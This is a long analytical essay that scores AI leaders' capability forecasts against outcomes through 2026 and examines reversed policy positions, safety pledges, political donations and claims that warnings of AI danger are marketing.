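Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code was a modest miss. One critic expected the figure to come true at Anthropic after 9 to 15 months, and in June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that AI produced most of the code at major AI companies. The critic was more troubled that Amodei had defended the forecast instead of admitting that it had missed, since he had an incentive to make both his judgement and AI progress look good. The critic was not sceptical about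 AI, and had put the chance of misaligned AI taking over the world within ten years at about 20%.

### Powerful AI by early 2027

Also in March 2025, Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. An earlier essay by Amodei, which the submission cited, described millions of copies of such a system that could work alone for days or weeks at 10 to 100 times human speed.

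Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025, turned this description into a test. Powerful AI should be able to do all or nearly all AI research without human help, most remote scientific research in most fields, and the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. If AI clearly could do none of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast would be false. The author gave the forecast a 6% chance of coming true.

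The post also worked backwards from the forecast to what should happen before then. If the forecast was right, AI should have fully automated research engineering, the work of building and running experiments at a lab, by December 2026. No lab had reported anything close to that by early December, though the strongest models were still unreleased. But AI had already proved unsolved theorems in mathematics, which was part of Amodei's description. The forecast period had a few months left, but the lack of automated research engineering was evidence against the forecast.

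The critic's reasoning has also held up only in part. It relied on METR's "time horizon", which measures how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate. The trend pointed to about three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026. METR recorded 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, well ahead of the trend that had made Anthropic's date look so unlikely.

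Amodei's wording has become less definite since the submission. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in January 2025 he told the World Economic Forum that "we will have" AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. A year later, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be one to two years away or "considerably further out". In June 2026 he called it likely if the trends behind recent progress lasted "only a year or two longer", which allows for mid-2028. Each statement is defensible, but he gave no probabilities, so readers cannot tell whether his forecast changed or just his wording.

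### Altman and Musk

Sam Altman made softer claims. In a January 2025 essay, *Reflections*, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and that in 2025 the first AI agents might "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produced. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, marks the agent prediction as missed. That grade is harsh because Altman wrote only that this "may" happen, but a prediction too hedged to be wrong wouldn't deserve much credit for coming true either. His June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, did better. It said that systems able to work out new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture came in May 2026. Neither essay gave a date for AGI, and nobody can test his July 2026 remark about being in the singularity.

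Elon Musk has repeatedly postponed his predicted date for AGI. Asked in May 2024 how long it would take, he answered "Next year", according to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026). Late in 2024 he predicted AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. By early 2026 he expected AGI by the end of that year, as the same website reported in *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026). 2025 had ended without general agreement that either kind of AI existed. Musk owns an AI company, so he gains from the excitement each forecast creates, and postponing the date does him little harm. He might also sincerely believe each forecast, since people who badly underestimate one deadline often underestimate the next.

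### Forecasts that were too slow

Since early 2025, most forecasters outside the labs have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. The general public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at forecasting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also expected too little. Company leaders mostly expected progress a little too soon, and reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have given good forecasts.

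| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was above most forecasters) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
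| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of believing company hype, so the comparison vindicates him. But he also admitted that he was wrong to give AI a 7% chance of solving a major mathematics problem by the end of 2027, and that he had misunderstood how benchmark scores grow. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

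Other forecasts did better. Epoch AI compared one group's predictions for the end of 2025 with the outcomes. The group's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, although its forecast for a test of computer hacking was 20 percentage points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged their forecasts "just right" on the whole. However, researchers' forecasts of when machines would outperform humans at every task have shifted sharply. The median date in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey was 13 years earlier than in their 2022 survey.

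Sceptics' predictions are harder to score because they seldom include dates. Todd gives one example that can be checked. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, predicted the kind of mathematical progress that followed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticizing AI hype, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

### "AI 2027" and its authors

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon surpasses people. They belong to the AI Futures Project and have documented their changes of mind better than any lab has. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the year by which each of them saw a 50% chance of AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work.

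| When they said it | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

They revised their forecasts partly because of ordinary evidence. Lifland shortened his timeline in 2022 after underestimating progress on two benchmarks, and lengthened it in July 2025 partly because he had corrected errors in the group's model. Kokotajlo lengthened his in February 2025 after colleagues argued that a gap would remain between passing benchmarks and doing real work. But Lifland also wrote that in 2024 he moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035 at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. Few forecasters admit to that kind of influence, and it must be common in labs where almost everyone expects AGI soon.

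Newspapers reported the longer timelines as a retreat from a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. According to the AI Futures Project, some of them had compared the scenario's date, which was the mode (the single most likely year), with new dates that were medians. A median falls later than the mode when a forecaster thinks AGI might take several decades. Kokotajlo's median did move later, but by less than three years in the nine months after publication.

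It then moved earlier again. Kokotajlo and Lifland also forecast when AI would reach "automated coder", the point at which a lab would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for this fell from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Todd cites the group's later estimate that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in "AI 2027". The scenario underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

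Kokotajlo's forecasting work benefits from short timelines, so lengthening his own in 2025 went against his interest. Some headlines mocked him for it, while Musk, who gave a new date without discussing the old one, avoided comparable ridicule.

### Hassabis and Legg

In the second half of 2026, Demis Hassabis said he expected AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). That points to 2028 or 2029, whereas in May he had kept 2030 as his central estimate. His definition of AGI is demanding because it requires human-level ability across the full range of mental tasks. He has proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could arrive at general relativity.

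Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, uses a lower bar. His "Minimal AGI" can do the mental tasks that most people typically do, while "full AGI" would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reported that he expected full AGI three to six years after Minimal AGI. On 25 November 2026 he raised his estimate for Minimal AGI before 2028 to a provisional 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). This is one of the few forecasts by a lab leader that someone could score, because it includes a probability, a deadline and a definition. Legg's Brier score will be 0.12 if Minimal AGI arrives in time and 0.42 if it doesn't. The definition is the forecast's weak point, because nobody has agreed which tasks count as typical.

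Legg had long been saying something similar. In 2009, the year before he helped found DeepMind, he published a probability curve for AGI that peaked in the mid-2020s and had an average date near 2028, according to Aigazine. He could not have chosen those dates to raise DeepMind's value or please Google. His forecast may have led him to start the company and so acquire a stake in AI progress.

### The LEAP panel

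The best ongoing source of forecasts to compare with those of lab leaders is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project of the Forecasting Research Institute. Each month, the institute asks the same questions of over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines experts broadly, as computer scientists, economists and technologists, so many of them do not build AI. The institute reports each group's answers separately, so readers can compare the forecasts of AI experts with those of skilled forecasters.

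The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports survey results from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as commercially available AI that outperforms at least 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it came, the median expert expected it in 2050 and superforecasters expected it in 2047.

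The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. On that assumption, experts put the chance of AGI at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these figures by the median chance that AGI arrives this century lowers them to about 40% and 60%. On this rough calculation, the chance of AGI passes 50% in the late 2050s, about three decades after Hassabis's dates. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since Hassabis's has no rule about cost. Panelists also had to predict when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which may be some time after it does.

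The Forecasting Research Institute misinterpreted answers to a similar question in the panel's first report, in 2025. It had asked experts what share of panelists would judge progress by 2030 to have been slow, moderate or rapid, and it presented their average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability they gave to that outcome. But someone who is certain that a quarter of panelists will say "rapid" has not given rapid progress a 25% chance. The institute revised the report after critics pointed out the mistake.

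The panel's clearest record of revision is a question about AI's impact by 2040, because the panel did not ask for AGI dates in the same form in 2025. The question uses a ten-point scale on which electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed.

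Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks at 80% success by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. The groups' median forecasts for the longest task AI would manage by the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours. METR reported a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

Even this panel's summaries have been disputed. Good Judgment, a company that employs many superforecasters, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) to a blog post in which the institute called them "bullish" about AI beating their forecasting scores. Good Judgment said the full report was more nuanced. It sells human forecasts, so it would rather customers did not expect AI to replace human forecasters soon.

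### Whether errors follow interests

At first sight, forecasters' errors match their incentives. Predicting short timelines helps lab leaders raise money and recruit, and their forecasts have been slightly too fast, while the forecasts of people with less to gain have been too slow. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors of a $30 trillion market while Amodei was warning about the speed of progress.

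However, forecasting that powerful AI will arrive soon can also hurt a company by inviting regulation. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Amodei used his forecast to urge American policymakers to treat powerful AI as possibly the gravest national security threat in a century. In September, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) because AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since the summer. Because investors and regulators give a company opposing incentives, almost any date a lab leader gives will serve some interest.

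Incentives explain the forecasts of slow progress least well. Academics may have reasons to sound cautious, but the general public underestimated progress too, and most people have no grant or reputation that depends on slow AI progress. They probably assumed that the next few years would resemble the last few. Lab leaders had seen unreleased models, so better information could explain why their forecasts were more accurate.

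Another test is whether researchers' forecasts change when they change jobs. Kokotajlo expected AGI by 2029 before he joined OpenAI, by 2027 while he was there, and still by 2027 for nearly a year after he resigned. His shares in OpenAI do not seem to have been why he kept to 2027, although his colleagues there may have influenced his forecast.

Too few forecasts have been settled to support many further conclusions. On 4 September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger listed 11 forecasts, of which five were settled and one had come true. The four misses were Amodei's on code, Altman's on agents, Musk's on AI smarter than any human, and an old prediction by Geoffrey Hinton that AI would make radiologists obsolete. All five settled forecasts said that AI would do something by a certain date. Such forecasts can fail only by being too early, so the 20% success rate cannot show whether anyone underestimated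 AI.

The results are also linked, because nearly every short-timeline forecast will look better if progress speeds up and fail if it stalls. Ten forecasts of AGI therefore amount to far fewer than ten independent tests. Musk's current forecast runs to the end of December 2026, Anthropic's to a few months later, and Legg's to the end of 2027.

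## Policy positions and safety pledges that were reversed

Companies that change a policy or abandon a promise may have new evidence, but often they also have new investors, new rivals or a new government to deal with. Private documents from before the change can help show which of these led to it. The largest collection comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company in 2024.

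### Openness and recruitment

*OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of messages from the lawsuit and OpenAI's own blog, shows that OpenAI's founders designed its December 2015 launch largely to attract researchers. In November, Greg Brockman told fellow co-founder Musk that the announcement should appeal to the research community, or at least to "the subset we want to hire". Musk wanted it to say that OpenAI was starting with $1 billion, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. Three days before the launch, he wrote, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent."

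OpenAI could not match its rivals' pay. In February 2016 it was offering new researchers a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus, while one person it hoped to hire was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook. It could instead offer a nonprofit mission and a promise to share its research.

On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded his co-founders an email warning that giving AI technology away might make the world more dangerous. Internal Tech Emails identifies the writer as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied that it would make sense for the company to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

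The founders disclosed part of this plan. In March 2016 Brockman wrote in a draft answer to a WIRED fact-checker that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He mentioned the safety reason but not recruitment. Both would have mattered to a researcher considering a large pay cut to work somewhere open.

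In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size or training data, and Sutskever told The Verge that the company had been "wrong" to share its work so openly. He may have been sincere, since his 2016 email also raised the danger. But he had expected the openness to be temporary from the start, so it is odd that he later called it a mistake. Competition had also become a reason for secrecy. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the 2026 trial, the defence said that OpenAI had dropped "open source" from its corporate documents to avoid speeding up its competitors.

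Both sides in the lawsuit quoted selectively. In its first public response to Musk, OpenAI (2024) used Sutskever's email to show that Musk had accepted a less open future. The quotation ended just before the clause about recruitment, although OpenAI attached the email to the post. OpenAI also wrote that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, far short of $1 billion. Musk had told his co-founders that the $1 billion figure was real because he would cover whatever others did not give.

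### The nonprofit promise

In 2017 OpenAI's founders concluded that AGI would need far more computing power than donations could buy, and began discussing a for-profit company. Musk wanted to control it, but the others refused. That September Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, told him that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). On 6 November Brockman wrote in his private journal, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He wrote that if they were setting up a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, three months later, "then it was a lie".

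Musk's lawyers presented Greg Brockman's diary entry as close to a confession. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a jury should hear the case, partly because the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026) points out that she was describing one possible reading.

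The next day OpenAI offered another reading in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which printed more of the entry, including a line in which Brockman drafted what the founders should say: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape". On this reading, Brockman was more scrupulous than fraudulent, because he was refusing to make a promise he might have to break.

The longer version only partly helps OpenAI. Later in the same entry, Brockman predicted that Musk could say, "correctly", that "we weren't honest with him in the end". The judge's order also cites assurances from Altman and Brockman in late 2017 and early 2018 that they still supported the nonprofit. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Brockman had also asked himself in September, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

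Musk's extracts were just as selective about his own position. His filing said he had insisted that OpenAI remain an essentially philanthropic endeavour. In the notes of the call, he asks how to turn the nonprofit into a company of that kind and adds that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground."

The court never decided whether anyone had deceived Musk, who dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial (The Next Web, *Brockman's diary called it a lie. Now a jury will hear it*). On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about two hours, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI because Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The judge accepted the verdict, and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict is therefore little help in judging OpenAI's honesty in 2017. The documents are also a poor sample of how its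 founders usually talked, because lawyers on both sides picked them from years of messages and had no reason to include exchanges in which people said the same things privately as they did in public.

Good evidence supports OpenAI's explanation for the change, that it needed the money. Musk told the company in December 2018 that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit, with a limit on investors' returns. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said this structure kept the company focused on its mission and that "binding legal commitments" capped profits.

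OpenAI abandoned its profit cap in a restructuring completed in October 2025. The nonprofit kept formal control and a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026. While the plan was still under review, the company's lawyers defended it in a letter to California's attorney general. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* argues that the letter showed OpenAI most feared anything that would slow its fundraising. Needing capital is a legitimate reason to change a company's structure. But the need for billions was already clear in 2017, and the 2023 testimony didn't tell a senator who found the cap reassuring how easily the company might replace it.

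### Licences, tests and approvals

OpenAI and Sam Altman have taken several positions on regulation since 2022.

| Date | Position | What had changed since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself high-risk | |
| May 2023 | Called for a US agency to license the most capable models | ChatGPT had launched, and Congress was worried about AI |
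| May 2025 | Called a "heavy-handed" approval process "disastrous" | Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden, and ChatGPT had passed 500 million weekly users |
| June 2026 | Asked for government-funded testing without required approvals | Trump had asked labs for voluntary testing, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public |

Altman supported regulation before OpenAI existed, so he did not invent the position for Congress. When he proposed the lab to Musk in May 2015, he wrote that they would "aggressively support all regulation". A month later he suggested holding back an open letter on the subject until the lab was under way, so he was already choosing when to announce his position.

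On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed", according to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. He did not want to burden small companies or open-source developers, and he said that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to AGI. IBM's witness told the same senators that the country did not need a new agency, so AI companies were not forced to take Altman's view. Six days later OpenAI proposed an international authority that could inspect the most capable systems and restrict their deployment, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

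In June 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act. In a paper sent to officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 should not be classified as high-risk by default, a label that would have subjected them to some of the law's strictest requirements. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not classify them that way. OpenAI said it had sent its comments at policymakers' request.

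The lobbying came eight months before the Senate hearing, so it does not show that Altman told senators one thing and then did another. It also fits his distinction between current and future models. But that distinction was convenient for OpenAI, which was asking for strict rules on systems nobody had built while resisting them on a product it was selling. In August 2024 it opposed a California bill on the safety of the largest models, arguing that the federal government should regulate such risks instead.

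On 8 May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked Sam Altman how harmful it would be to create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI", according to a machine transcript from Coconote. Altman said it would be "disastrous".

The questioner had already called the approach heavy-handed, so a witness could hardly praise it, and Altman did not reject all regulation that day. When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked whether rules should depend on the level of risk, he agreed and said that AI needed some guardrails. But he was less enthusiastic than the other witnesses. When a senator asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set standards for AI, the other three said yes, while Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

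Altman's 2023 and 2025 testimonies are hard to reconcile. In 2023 he argued for licences because AGI was coming, though perhaps not for a long time. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) told senators that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. That should have strengthened his case for licences, but the written testimony neither repeated the proposal nor explained why he had dropped it.

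Both OpenAI and the administration had changed by then. Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S* that half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by the summer of 2024, and that nearly 20% of the company now worked in sales. The new administration wanted to remove barriers to AI development and beat China. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was mostly representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes".

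Altman might also have changed his mind for good reasons. OpenAI had released several stronger models without a catastrophe, and he told the senators that America's lead over China was "not a huge amount of time". Someone who believed both things could decide that delay had become the greater danger. He could have given Congress these reasons as a correction of his earlier advice.

In June 2026 Altman returned to Washington to argue against requiring government approval for new models and ask Congress for more money for the Commerce Department's testing programme. Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals*, noted that federal requirements could hurt profits if they slowed releases, and that OpenAI was preparing to file for a share sale. This time he opposed approvals in general, so Cruz's loaded wording cannot explain his position.

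Altman reversed his position on whether the government should have the power to stop a model's release. In 2023 he asked for tests that a model must pass before release and licences that an agency can take away, both of which are forms of approval. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* called his stance consistent because OpenAI had long supported evaluation and resisted the need for clearance, but he was consistent only in his support for testing.

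On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used a rarely invoked authority against Anthropic, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). Its ban on foreign access forced Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners, then released it widely on 9 July after getting what it called a green light. Altman then said that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", according to *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026).

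Altman declared his opposition to required approvals before the June order, so experience with the order cannot have caused that opposition. Companies do learn how burdensome rules are by living under them, and the senators who wrote the August letter also found the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". A lab could object to that approach and still support the agency Altman described in 2023, with published standards and independent audits.

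### Pledges on computing power and pauses

A pledge is easier to check than a policy position if it includes an amount and a deadline. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, which had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen sources, that the team had never received close to that share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. OpenAI had just disbanded the team after its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

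The promise was loosely worded. According to Fortune's sources, OpenAI never told the team whether it would get a fixed amount each year or most of it near the end. The promise also covered only the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. If, hypothetically, OpenAI's total had grown tenfold within four years, 20% of the original amount would have been only 2% of the new total. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while giving safety a small and shrinking share. Less than a year into the four-year period, it had not strictly broken the promise, but once the team was gone, it could no longer keep it in its original form.

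ChatGPT's success had created more demand for computing power than anyone at OpenAI expected, which is an innocent explanation for the shortage. But a reserved share matters only when other teams want the same machines, so the shortage also showed how reliable the pledge was. Researchers who joined the team for the promised computing power had already taken the job by then.

In February 2026 Anthropic openly dropped its best-known promise, the unilateral commitment in its 2023 responsible scaling policy to pause training if safeguards fell behind. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping would help nobody if competitors carried on. The company also argued that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous, and that governments had been slow to act. It promised regular public reports on risk and published separate recommendations for the industry.

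Anthropic could have learned about the second and third of these reasons, unclear tests and slow governments, only by trying. Competition is a weaker excuse. A unilateral promise is useful only when rivals have not made the same one, and Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals. Its leaders might reasonably have hoped that other companies would copy the pledge or that governments would turn it into law. Neither happened, so the pledge became a competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew it in the situation where outsiders most needed it.

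On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it had warned about. The organisers also cited the February decision. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. People who disagree about the danger can still agree that a company has contradicted itself. With Anthropic soon to sell shares, some accelerationists may also have enjoyed embarrassing a company known for its warnings.

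Twelve days later, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The delay was consistent with his September call for slower progress, but it also came when Anthropic badly needed to look careful.

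Delaying a flagship model costs a company money, so the decision is better evidence of concern than another essay would have been. But the sacrifice was modest. Smaller research projects continued, and *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The pause also did not restore what Anthropic had removed in February. Under the old policy, outsiders knew in advance what would make the company stop, whereas Amodei chose this pause himself and can decide when to end it.

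### Political spending

Political donations are another way to check a stated position, because they show which laws people will pay to pass or block. In August 2025 Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the backers of a new political fund, Leading the Future, which started with more than $100 million in commitments. The fund favours a single national framework over separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, who had sponsored a state bill requiring frontier labs to publish safety plans.

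Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to a fund that supports Trump, whose administration was trying to stop states from regulating AI. Brockman told WIRED that his political giving served OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. The money was his own, and people at OpenAI disagree about politics. Still, these donations fit Altman's 2025 Senate testimony much better than his 2023 testimony, and they make it less likely that he was only being polite to Cruz in 2025.

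In February 2026, the same month it dropped its pause commitments, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The two decisions are consistent if Anthropic had concluded, as it said, that restraint works only when the law applies it to everyone. The gift is weaker evidence that Anthropic is willing to accept strict rules, partly because critics argue that a company can use such rules against its rivals. The gift was also small, at about 0.03% of the company's annual revenue as of September.

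## Whether warnings of danger are marketing

Anthropic warns that AI could be catastrophic and also sells AI, so some critics treat its warnings as marketing. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team and now invests in AI startups, made this argument in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. He wrote that a few entrepreneurs use the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors, since anything "so powerful that it can destroy the world" must be worth a lot. Frightening claims bring cheap publicity and let a company present its own product as the safe one. Large developers have also pressed governments for rules that burden competitors, including those who give their models away.

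Ng did not think all of this was calculated. He had seen people give mild warnings, receive attention and praise, become more alarmist, and then feel bound to stay consistent. He also cautioned that any one person's motives are hard to guess, and disclosed that he strongly favours open source, which strict rules on developers could restrict.

Warnings of danger may attract recruits as well as investors. The website The State of AI argues that talk of existential risk was an easy way for Anthropic to distinguish itself from other labs, and that it drew in Jacob Coxon, who later resigned in alarm. A lab that recruits with warnings will hire some people who believe the warnings and may later hold the company to them.

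On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that regulation comes to serve the industry it is meant to govern. Sacks blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. He was answering an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), which described AI systems as having something complex inside them that people can neither fully explain nor predict, and called this "inherently very scary".

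Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Dario Amodei replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed out that SB 53, the California safety law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that Anthropic would gain nothing by damaging startups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

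The exemption is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted this law to crush small rivals. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, so the law applied to it. The exemption is a weaker answer to the broader charge, because a rule can also hurt large competitors that have spent less on safety and startups that hope to grow past the threshold. Amodei also wrote his statement with an audience in mind, and much of it listed ways Anthropic agreed with the Trump administration.

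### Two models held back

Critics have long suspected that labs withhold models to make them seem powerful. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, reporting no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then two computer science graduates had trained a similar model.

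OpenAI wasn't selling a language model in 2019, but it had reason to impress investors. It set up its for-profit arm a month after announcing GPT-2, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The caution may still have been sincere. Clark, who according to Willison was at OpenAI when it first trained GPT-2, later spent years warning about AI. Spammers and propagandists did start using language models once the models were much better, so OpenAI correctly identified the kind of danger but apparently overestimated how much of it GPT-2 posed.

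In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, saying the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that defenders needed a head start. It gave access to selected organisations that maintain important programs. Outsiders could check this claim much more easily than a prediction about fake news, because a software flaw either exists or does not. Mozilla soon reported fixing hundreds of flaws the model had found in its Firefox browser.

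The restriction probably also made Mythos more desirable, since customers want what only a few companies can have. To a sceptic, the two cases would have looked much the same when each was announced. Only later evidence showed which warning was better founded, and a theory about the companies' motives would not have predicted that.

### Who warns, and when

If warnings of danger were mainly a sales technique, the companies with the most AI to sell should warn the most. They should also have started once they had products, and continued as sales grew.

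In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*. Leaders of the richest companies selling AI have mostly played down the danger. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that an AI overlord was not something to worry about. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has perhaps earned more from AI than any other, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Exceptions include Elon Musk, who has warned about AI for more than a decade while building a company that sells it, and Microsoft's chief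 technology officer, who signed the 2023 statement.

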